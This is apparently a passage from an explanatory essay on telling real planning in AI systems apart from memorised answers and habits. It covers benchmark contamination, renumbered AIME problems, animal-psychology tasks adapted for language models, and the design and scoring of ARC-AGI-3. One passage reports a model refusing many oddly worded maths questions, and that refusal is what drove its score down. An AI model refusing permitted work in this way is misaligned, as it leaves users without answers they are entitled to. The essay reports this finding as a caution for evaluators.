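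A tester can instead use items that people wrote after the model's training ended. The model cannot have stored these items, but a new item may closely resemble an old one, as competition problems often do. The protection is also lost if the harness lets the model search the web, and it does not extend to later models. For example, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) used 25 public games from ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation's later benchmark, but two of the models in the study, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, came out after the games had become public. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and each game's identity, which removes the most obvious cues, but they accept that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or responds.

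### Renumbered and reworded items

Writing good problems takes time, so many researchers alter old ones. Rewording alone is a weak precaution because a model that recognises the problem can still give the stored answer, which remains correct. Changing the numbers in a problem changes the answer as well.

The best-known renumbering study is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. It filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test, and tested 25 models. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the model's scores on the new versions. The drop was large for some small models and negligible for GPT-4o. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names.

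Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much the scores varied from version to version, by more than 12 points for one model and around 15 for another. Much of that could be chance. If a model gets 80% of questions right and every answer is an independent draw, the standard error on 100 questions is 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 versions would typically differ by about 18. The tendency for the original questions to score higher is more telling, although all 25 models answered the same originals, and a slightly easier set of numbers would have helped every one of them. (People often quote a fall of up to 65% from this paper. It comes from a separate experiment that added an irrelevant remark to each question, for example that some of the kiwis were smaller than average.)

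The effect has since disappeared on questions this easy. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each original problem, a language model wrote a template, along with one program to draw new values and another to compute the answer. The programs had to produce the known answer from the original values. The problems came from GSM8K, two years of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard as the AIME but much less widely used. Experts checked all 220 items from the two AIME sets and Beyond-AIME and accepted every one.

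| Benchmark | Original problems | Average score on originals | Average score on new versions | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | 16 of 16 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the drops in AIME scores to familiarity with specific problems. The 2024 problems had circulated for a year longer than the 2025 problems, and scores on them dropped twice as much. Scores on Beyond-AIME, which is just as difficult and was rewritten in the same way, hardly changed. The difference between the two years also persisted when other language models wrote the new versions.

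The comparison with Beyond-AIME makes this study much stronger than a before-and-after test alone. Its weak point is that each AIME year has only 30 problems. The published confidence intervals reflect differences between models, but a few awkward new versions would lower the scores of all 16 models at once. In one failure the paper describes, a model considered only four cases, as the original solution does, although the new numbers required more. The model may have memorised the original solution, or the longer version may have been harder for it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that only the training data could confirm contamination. They suggest repeating the comparison on problems published after every model's cutoff, where scores should not drop if their explanation is correct.

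Changing the numbers in a problem does not rule out the possibility that a model has stored the method with blanks for the numbers. Such a model can get every new version right but may still fail on a problem that needs a different method.

### Generated items and dense coverage

A program that generates whole new items can supply as many as a tester wants, so nobody can store them all. But a developer can use the same program, or an imitation of it, to generate practice material. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) reports that generated puzzles raised first-attempt accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set from 54% to 68%, with the same network design and training schedule. The winner of the Foundation's 2025 contest also made heavy use of generated puzzles and scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set.

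Neither result involves cheating, and practice can produce real skill, but it can also change what the test measures. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles of the same kind, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. Over millions of puzzles, this training could cover the possible puzzles so densely that the model would hardly need to adapt to a new one. The Foundation believes something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2.

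Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation sent the grids as arrays of digits, without naming the benchmark or mentioning its colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which match the benchmark's colour code. Nothing in the digits connects 3 with green, so the model's training data almost certainly included that code.

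That is strong evidence of exposure to ARC material but weaker evidence of dense coverage, because a model could also learn the colours from the public puzzles and the many web pages about them. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

If coverage is dense, keeping the test secret no longer helps much. Suppose the puzzles use 10,000 equally common types of rule, and the organisers draw the secret set from the same source as the published examples. Training on 1,000 puzzles from that source would cover about 10% of the types. With 100,000 training puzzles, the chance that a new puzzle uses a type missing from the training data is about *e*^−10, or 1 in 22,000. A secret set of 120 puzzles would then almost certainly contain no new type, even if the organisers chose the puzzles at random and nobody leaked them.

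Real puzzles don't divide so neatly into types, and ARC's designers tried to give each one its own logic, so nobody outside the companies knows how dense the coverage is. The Foundation concludes that secret test items must come from a different distribution from any public examples, much as the delivery robot needed testing in different kinds of cities.

### Estimating the stored share

When a tester has both old and fresh items, a simple model gives an idea of how much storage could be involved. Let *c* be the share of old items whose answers the system has stored, and *g* its success rate on fresh items. If it always gets stored items right and solves the remaining old items as often as fresh ones, then

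score on old items = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g*

so *c* = (old score − *g*) / (1 − *g*). Suppose a system scores 80% on old items and 50% on fresh ones. Then *c* = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Out of 100 old items, it has stored 60 and solves half of the other 40, which makes 80.

With 100 items in each set, the standard error of the gap is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.064. The gap of 0.30 is about 4.7 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate of *c* is less precise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.42 to 0.78.

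That interval covers only sampling error. The most important assumption is that the two sets are equally difficult. If a system with nothing stored would score 60% on the old items and 50% on the fresh ones, *c* falls to 0.5. If it would score 80% on the old items, *c* is zero and the whole gap comes from difficulty. The formula also assumes that:

- stored items always produce right answers (if they do so only 90% of the time, *c* rises to 0.75);
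- the stored items are no easier than the rest (if the system stored only items that it could have solved anyway, there would be no gap to measure);
- the fresh items are really fresh, and the system has the same time, tools and instructions for both sets.

The formula gives a stored share of 0.48 for AIME 2024, 0.25 for AIME 2025 and 0.02 for Beyond-AIME when applied to the averages from Cheng and colleagues. These are the shares that would be needed for storage to explain the whole drop, not measured shares. AIME 2024 has so few problems that the gap for a single model with the average scores would be only about 1.6 standard errors if the items are independent.

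### Why scores drop and why they stay level

A system can do worse on fresh items for reasons unrelated to memory, such as the items being longer. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), models trained for ARC solved 30% to 33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test inputs, but only 3 to 5 of 30 puzzles from a different generator. This drop is what one would expect if the models had memorised a pattern, but puzzle size could also account for some of it. A typical puzzle from the new generator took up almost twice as many tokens, and when the researchers halved the amount of reasoning they allowed, the models solved only one of the 30. The experiment does not show how much of the drop was due to size.

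New items also tend to have more errors than old ones that many people have checked. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-graded answers on several physics benchmarks and found that faults in the benchmarks caused 63% of the apparent errors they audited. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected problems in at least one of four attempts.

Sometimes a system scores poorly because it doesn't attempt the task. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by distorting the syntax, and Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by an average of 52%. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model had refused to answer an unusual number of questions, and that its reasoning had not failed. Anyone who saw only a score that counted refusals as wrong answers would have misread the cause of the drop.

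Testers can guard against most of this. They can give both sets to people who have seen neither, or to an older model that finished training before either set existed. If those test-takers also do worse on the fresh items, the fresh items are probably harder. They can also read a sample of the failures and report refusals separately.

Similar scores on old and fresh items are also hard to interpret. If a system already scores near 100%, stored answers can raise its score only slightly. For example, a system that solves 95% of fresh items and has stored the answers to half of the old ones will score 97.5% on the old set, and a test with 100 items in each set would usually miss the difference. Fewer mistakes in the fresh items can also hide a drop. In the GSM8K comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the share of questions that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong fell from 2.12% to 0.76% after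 rewriting, which suggests that the new versions contained fewer mistakes. And if training densely covered both the old and the fresh items, the scores will match even if the system can do little else.

Even if a tester could exclude all of that, a level score would show only that the system has a method that works on new items. A pocket calculator can add numbers nobody has typed into it before, without having goals or keeping track of a situation. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) found a similar limitation in four language models, using the same 100 arithmetic problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues. The stronger models coped well with rewording, spelling errors and changes of layout. But when Golsefid gave problems an impossible premise, all four models did badly and tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing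 out that there was none.

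## Changing the goal, the rules or the map

A system can succeed on new items out of habit, like the robot that always takes the next bridge upstream. To separate planning from habit, a tester makes a change after which a planner must act differently from a system acting from habit, gives the system information about the change, and observes its first response. Later responses are weaker evidence, because a system that learns only from reward will also adapt after enough failures.

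The right change depends on which imitator the tester wants to rule out. In 1892 George Romanes described a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing at the doorpost with her hind legs. Kozzy Voudouris, in a post for the CFI, a research centre that studies AI with the methods of animal psychology, points out that each explanation of this behaviour makes a different prediction. A cat that understood the latch could probably open a slightly different door, while one that had learned by trial and error probably could not. If the cat had learned to connect the door's colour with the action, repainting the door might be enough to make her fail.

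### Devaluing a reward

The classic test of this sort is outcome devaluation, which the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used on rats in the early 1980s. The experimenter makes a reward worthless after training, then checks whether the trained action stops before the animal can relearn it. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers:

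1. A rat learns to press two levers, which deliver pellets of different flavours.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness, so that the rat comes to dislike it.
3. The rat goes back to the levers, which now deliver nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses on each.

If the rat chooses by predicting what each lever will deliver, it should prefer the lever that delivers the flavour it still likes. A rat that presses out of habit should treat the levers alike, because both were equally rewarding in the past and neither has ever delivered a pellet it disliked.

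The levers have to be empty because a model-free rat could otherwise learn during the test to avoid the one that delivers the spoiled pellet. Suppose the rat values each lever at 1, and after every press it moves that lever's value a fifth of the way toward the value of what it has just received. If the lever still delivered the spoiled pellet, now worth 0, the lever's value would fall to 0.8 after one press, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. Over a long session the rat would abandon the lever much as a planner does. When both levers are empty, pressing them gives the rat no new reason to prefer one. The second lever also controls for the possibility that illness has made the rat less keen to press anything.

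Rats usually pass this test after moderate training. After much longer training, they can fail it by continuing to work for food that made them ill. Researchers commonly interpret this as a shift from model-based to model-free choice. The same animal can therefore plan at one point and act from habit later, so the result describes how it chose in one task at one stage of practice. It would make sense to test an AI system both on tasks that are common in its training data and on tasks that are rare there.

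Garrett and colleagues (2023) argue in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* that an animal that plans can also fail a devaluation test, although failure is usually taken as a sign of habit. For instance, a rat might think the pellets cause illness only in the cage where it got ill, and reasonably expect them to be fine in the cage with the levers. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that an animal predicts outcomes than failing is that it acts from habit.

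### The two-step task

Devaluation provides useful data only once per reward, because the change can surprise an animal only once. In 2011 the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a task that provides such data many times. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the design. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state X 70% of the time and state Y the other 30%, and B does the reverse. In either state, the participant then chooses between two more options that may give a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant always has something to learn.

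Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in Y by the rare route and receives a reward, which counts as 1. For simplicity, each state has a single value, and every value starts at 0.5. The learner moves a value halfway toward the latest outcome.

- **Model-free choice** credits the action. A rises to 0.75 and B stays at 0.5, so the learner repeats A.
- **Model-based choice** credits the state. Y rises to 0.75 and X stays at 0.5. A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The learner switches to B, because B is the usual way to reach Y.

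| What happened after choosing A | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Common route to X, reward | Repeat A | Repeat A |
| Common route to X, no reward | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| Rare route to Y, reward | Repeat A | Switch to B |
| Rare route to Y, no reward | Switch to B | Repeat A |

Only the rare trials distinguish the model-free learner from the model-based one, and their total rewards are too similar to tell them apart. When Akam and colleagues simulated the task with the best settings for each learner, the model-free one earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the model-based one on 55.7%. Choosing at random earns a reward on 50%.

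The task is also relevant to integration, because no single ability is enough to produce the model-based pattern. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists three requirements: learning from feedback, evaluating the first choice by where it tends to lead, and remembering that choice until the outcome arrives. In people, a second task that occupies working memory weakens the model-based pattern.

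### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues also showed that a system can produce the model-based pattern without predicting where any action leads. They used a simplified task in which planning increased rewards more than in the original, a change researchers need if animals are to make the effort to plan. The common route had a probability of 80%, and each state had only one option. One state had an 80% chance of reward and the other 20%, and these chances switched between the states over time. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

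The standard analysis, which compares how often a participant repeats a first choice after each of the four kinds of trial in the table above, went wrong straight away. A purely model-free learner showed the planner's pattern, although it ignored which route it had travelled. Suppose X is currently the good state. Picking A leads to a common route with a reward on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials, and to a rare route with a reward on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. For B, both figures are 16%. A reward by the common route therefore mostly indicates that the learner had picked the better option. It usually did so because it already strongly preferred that option, so it picks it again. Akam and colleagues removed the false pattern by adding a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice was the better one.

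Two other strategies are harder to detect. The first, "reward-as-cue", treats the last outcome as a signal. Through ordinary model-free learning, it settles on four fixed responses: choose A after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and choose B after a reward in Y or no reward in X. These are exactly the planner's choices in the table. The strategy works because where a reward appeared is a clue to which first choice will lead to reward next.

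The "latent-state" strategy keeps a running estimate of which state is good. If it starts with both states equally likely and finds a reward in Y, the probability that Y is good rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. It then applies a fixed rule, "when Y is good, choose B". In the simulations it earned about as much as the planner. It has a record of the situation, which is part of integrated agency on the working definition, but it never infers that B leads to Y.

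Several additions help to tell these strategies from planning:

- **Looking further back.** A planner's choices depend on rewards from many earlier trials, with the influence fading gradually. Reward-as-cue responds only to the last trial. The latent-state strategy passes this check, because its influence fades gradually too.
- **Fitting each strategy to the data.** Akam and colleagues could separate the latent-state strategy from planning by asking which of them made the observed choices more probable. But they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while a person typically does about 200 trials.
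- **Limiting practice.** A participant has to see the good state change several times before it can learn the shortcuts. This is little protection with a language model, whose training data may well include descriptions of the task and its solution.
- **Reversing the routes.** From time to time the experimenter makes A lead mostly to Y and B mostly to X.

The last of these is the strongest. Once a planner has noticed a reversal, it responds to a reward in Y by choosing A, while both imitators still choose B. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports an experiment that used such reversals partly to block habits of this kind. A system could still learn a fixed response for each combination of good state and current routes, since there are only four, so the reversals make imitation harder to learn but do not rule it out.

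Changing the routes also exposes imitators of planning that would pass a devaluation test. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews work on the successor representation, a stored summary of which states usually follow from each starting point. Suppose the left door leads to a room with $10 and the right door to a room with $1, each through its own corridor. A learner with a successor representation remembers which room each door leads to and looks up what the rooms are currently worth. If somebody swaps the money and shows it the rooms, it picks the right door next time. If somebody instead swaps the ends of the corridors, and lets it learn this only by starting in the corridors, never at the doors, it keeps picking the left door. A planner adapts in both cases, since it can combine what it learned about the corridors with what it knows about the doors. A claim that a system plans therefore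 needs both a test that changes the goal and a test that changes the map.

### A route-finder that could not handle detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the map for a network that had learned to give directions. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on journeys through Manhattan based on taxi records. Each journey gave an origin, destination and string of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on the shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with some noise in the distances, and a third on random walks.

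The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were possible to drive, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. No test journey had the same origin and destination as a training journey. The researchers then replaced some of each network's turns with the legal turn it had rated least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

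| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The figures are the share of journeys that stayed valid. The shortest-path network's training journeys averaged about 38 turns (120 million tokens divided by 2.9 million journeys, less the origin, the destination and the end marker). If the test journeys were about as long, 0.99^38 = 68% of those in the 1% column would have had no detour. The network completed 66% of all the journeys in that column, so it seems to have failed almost every time it was forced off its route at least once. It had the information it needed, because the forced turn appeared in its input like any other.

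Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' directions. They took 6,400 journeys from the random-walk network and added a street wherever the directions required one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and others that had to pass over neighbouring streets. When they added random mistakes to correct journeys at the same rate as the network's, the map stayed much closer to Manhattan, so random mistakes would not explain the distortion. In another test, they gave each network two different routes that ended at the same intersection, with the same destination. The same onward journeys should be possible after either route. The random-walk network scored 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-path network scored 0.10.

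They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since shown that this is wrong for the random-walk network. They could identify the current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and found that this activity also encoded most of the streets between them. The network's problem was keeping track of its position. Training journeys began about 9 moves from the destination, while the journeys used to draw the map had a median distance of 32. Repeated detours also left the network far from its destination after many moves, which had almost never happened in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for its true position, its success under heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%.

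Under the working definition, losing one's place is still a failure, but of the record of the situation rather than the world model. The detour test changed both the route and how unfamiliar the journey was, so its result could not show which change mattered. The original verdict is much better supported for the shortest-path network. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in a network trained on shortest routes, and it completed none of the journeys with heavy detours. In this case at least, collapse after a single detour was better evidence of a missing map than partial failure under constant interference.

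### Language models and changed rules

The psychologists' tasks are easy to give to a language model because a tester can describe every trial in text. *CogBench* (2024) uses the two-step task to score how model-based a language model's choices are, by default over 100 runs of 20 rounds each. Rare routes occur on 30% of rounds, so each run has only about six informative rounds, and the score depends on pooling many runs.

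*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave a simplified two-step task to Llama, Meta's language model. Llama earned well above chance and often found the best policy. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, fitted its choices better than a short-sighted rule did, with misfit scores of 2,729 and 2,864 respectively (lower is better). So a language model can learn from delayed reward within a single conversation, and high earnings were again compatible with model-free choice.

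*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* examines Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. People often show the model-based pattern, so a system that predicts their choices accurately will show it too, whether or not it can plan for itself.

For 2025 models, the clearest results come from a task with changing rules. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a participant matches cards by colour, shape or number and hears only whether each match was right. After a run of correct answers the rule changes without warning. Someone who keeps sorting by the old rule is perseverating, in the psychologists' term. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports these averages for the easier version:

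| Model | Accuracy | Perseveration rate | Rules completed | Trials to complete the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 1% | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0% | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 1% | 6 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% | 32% | 1 | 38 |

An accuracy of 83% means one mistake in every six cards. Because the rule changes without notice, even a perfect participant must make some mistakes to discover the change. The most important response in this kind of task is the first one after the system learns that the old rule no longer works. Four of the five models adapted almost at once. In a longer version with eight rules, Claude Sonnet 4 still completed them all, but its perseveration rate rose to 7%.

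This is good evidence of error correction, one of the five components of integrated agency. It is weak evidence of prediction, because a short program could do nearly as well by keeping a rule until it gives a wrong answer and then trying another. The test is decades old and well documented, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of it.

An older language model did less well on a similar point. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that it consistently made more perseverative errors than other errors on this task. Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why simpler tests can miss such rigidity. If each option's odds stay fixed, a model can choose rigidly and still earn a high average, because it never has to give up what it has learned.

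### Weak skill or missing integration

Grok 4.1 Fast needed 38 trials to complete the first rule, before anything had changed, so its apparent failure to adapt may come from trouble with the task itself. The same doubt applies to altered-rule tests generally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour.

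The way a problem is presented can greatly change a model's score. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), since revised to cover newer models, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved none of the problems when the prompt only described the problem or when it included one worked example. It solved 90% with a prompt for tracking the state of the blocks, and 99% when the problems were in PDDL, a formal language for planning. A tester who used only the plain prompt would have concluded that the model could not plan in this domain. PDDL doesn't always work best, since the same model solved 65% of a set of elevator problems in PDDL and 87% with a worked example.

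Small differences in skill also become large differences in success rate over a long task. Suppose a system applies a familiar rule correctly 99% of the time and a new one 95% of the time. If a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, the system will succeed on about 82% of the original tasks (0.99^20) and 36% of the changed ones (0.95^20). The 46-point drop looks like a failure to adopt the new rule, but the system may have applied that rule as well as it could at every step.

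The main control is to check that the system understood the change. In an example Voudouris discusses, language models read about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and correctly inferred that a person who had seen only the label would expect chocolate. When the researcher made the bag transparent, the models still answered chocolate. Before concluding that they couldn't reason about what people believe, a tester should ask them whether the person can see the popcorn. If a model says no, it has misunderstood the scene, and its answer about belief is uninformative. If it says yes but still answers chocolate, it has failed to use a relevant fact that it has, as we would expect if it lacked integration.

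Good comprehension questions require the system to apply the new rule. "If you delete this file, will a search of the archive find it?" is better than "What does the delete command do now?", which the system can answer by repeating a sentence from the prompt. The tester can also use single-step questions to measure the system's single-step success rate, 95% in the calculation above, and then compare its actual success on long tasks with the predicted 36%. A score well below 36% suggests that the system knows the rule but does not consistently act on it.

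Asking a system about a change can remind it of the change. Experimenters avoid this with rats by waiting until after the lever test to check that the animals refuse the devalued food. With a language model, the tester can instead copy the conversation just after the change is announced, question one copy, and let the other continue the task.

Participants can also misunderstand the task in less obvious ways. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* argues that a simple division into model-free and model-based learning cannot explain people's choices in the two-step task. A participant who plans carefully with a mistaken picture of the task may seem to act out of habit. The tester can check for this by asking the participant to predict, for example, which state A will probably lead to, and seeing whether the participant's choices make sense given the answers.

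Another control tests whether a system struggles because the new rule is hard or because it has trouble giving up the old one. The tester gives the new rule to a fresh copy of the system that has not seen the old one. If the fresh copy does well and the practised copy does badly, practice with the old rule is probably the cause. Invented commands suit this test better than words like "delete", which already have a strong meaning from training. If the tester swaps the meanings of two invented commands halfway through, training favours neither the old rule nor the new one.

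### Building a matched pair

A tester can combine these precautions in a pair of tasks that differ only in the change under study. For the delivery robot, both tasks might use the same city, parcel and address. In one, the robot receives a message that the bridge on its route has closed. In the other, it receives a message of the same length that a bridge it had no reason to use has closed.

1. Write down the imitators to rule out, such as a stored route, a cue or a successor representation, and what each would do after the change. Keep only changes for which at least one of them acts differently from a planner.
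2. Change the goal, a rule or the map, and only one of them at a time. Leave the old response available, so that the system can make the mistake.
3. Match the length, wording and difficulty of the two versions. Have people or a fresh copy of the system attempt both, and make sure that the changed task does not also involve much longer or stranger journeys.
4. Announce the change where the system will receive it, and use a separate copy to check that the system can apply it.
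5. Score the first decision at which a planner and the imitators part ways. Record later decisions separately, as evidence of learning.
6. Repeat with different changes, and compare the two versions. A robot that changes its route in 85% of runs when its own bridge closes, and in 10% when another bridge does, is responding to what the closure means for its journey. One that changes its route in 85% and 80% of runs is mostly responding to the word "closed".

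## Testing in unfamiliar environments: ARC-AGI-3

A robot that receives a message about a closed bridge only has to use information that someone has given it. In an unfamiliar environment, it has to find such information itself and perhaps also work out its goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) designed ARC-AGI-3 to test this. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, and by November one had scored 100%. In between, people argued about which system the test had measured and whether training on similar games could explain the rise.

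### What the player sees and does

The benchmark consists of 135 small video games that the Foundation's studio designed by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action at a time. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. In ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to transform it several times before it reaches the goal. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of objects to bring them to set heights.

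Each game has a series of levels. The first is easy and lets the player discover how the controls work, while later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games test:

- exploration, which means getting information by acting, such as pressing a key to see what moves;
- modelling, or turning those observations into a world model;
- goal-setting, or identifying a state worth reaching without being told what it is;
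- planning and execution, which means finding actions that lead to that state and correcting course when something unexpected happens.

Together these cover the five components of integrated agency, and exploration is an additional demand. Goal-setting is tested only in a narrow sense, because the prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, leaving it to discover what counts as winning.

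### The safeguards

The games have no instructions, words, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go", so a model can't rely much on what it has read. A player needs only basic notions, for example that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals. The games' names are short codes, because a descriptive name could give away the aim.

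Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through the companies' servers, and keeps another 55 for its own competition. The private games have a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and little overlap with them. The Foundation designed them this way because the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 may have been too similar to the published ones.

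The designers also checked that the games differ from each other by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. Suppose games A and B each have a separate 300-line program that solves them. If a single program of 300 lines or fewer can solve both, it is at least 50% shorter than the two programs combined, and the games are probably too similar. This test is sensible because games with the same mechanics can share code. But it only compares games that the designers have, so it can't show whether a company has privately generated similar games for training.

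Another safeguard limits wins by luck. The designers' software maps each level's possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. They use this map to calculate, or at least put a bound on, how often random play would win, and their limit is 1 in 10,000. They allow a higher rate on the opening levels, and a random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a trial run that preceded this safeguard. The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise searched more or less at random. It completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. The sixth level of vc33, by comparison, takes about 50 actions.

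Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. In all, 486 people tested 414 candidate games. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

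### Scoring by the number of actions

A player can eventually win many games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions each level takes. Let *h* be the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed the level, and let *a* be the number the system used. Then

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

The benchmark caps the ratio *h*/*a* at 1.15, so a system that finds a very short solution gains only a little extra credit. An uncompleted level scores 0. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

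Suppose people need 10 actions on each of five levels. A system takes 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions on the first four and fails the fifth.

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | Failed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 4.75/15, or about 32%, although the system completed 80% of the levels. The weights matter because a system can win the early levels by luck or with only a partial grasp of the rules. The Foundation stops a system that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This saves money and has little effect on the score, since a level completed with that many actions earns only (1/5)² = 4%.

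One consequence of these rules is that scores can rise much more abruptly than skill. Suppose a system plays as efficiently as people do, has the same chance of completing every level, and has to complete each level before it can attempt the next. In a five-level game, its expected score would be:

| Chance of completing each level | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 69% |
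| 99% | 96% |

A system can therefore score below 1% despite some success on opening levels, and a jump from 12% to 69% does not mean that a new ability has suddenly appeared.

### A stored list of moves with a perfect score

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that human players made. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists what appears to be the same program at 95.3%. The games are deterministic, so a list of moves that wins once wins every time, and the program needs no information from the screen.

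The list is a real response table, though a partial and very small one. The public games have 183 levels (Bedi, 2026, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*). If each took 50 actions, the list would have 9,150 entries. An action is a key, an undo or a click on one of 4,096 cells, which 13 bits can encode, so the whole list would fit in about 15 kilobytes. It contains no goal, no record of the situation and no predictions, but it scores as well as an excellent player.

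The program would have no recorded moves for a private game, and moves from a different game would probably do little better than random ones. A larger table could not cover the private games by storing a move for every possible screen, because 4,096 cells in 16 colours allow 16^4096, or about 10^4,932, different screens. The program shows that a perfect score on the public games proves nothing by itself, so the Foundation leaves those games out of its official scores.

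Stored help can also be a manual rather than a list of moves. Bedi reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This is a fair test of planning, because Gemini still had to read the screen and apply the rules, but GPT-5.6 had already done much of the exploration.

The harness can store knowledge of the games too. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on all 25. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. This shows that the model could read the screens and send valid actions, since it needed only the right strategy to win. With the same harness, it still scored 0% on another game, BP35, so the strategy did not carry over to every game.

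### The scores from March to November 2026

These are scores on the semi-private games:

| Date | Model | Score |
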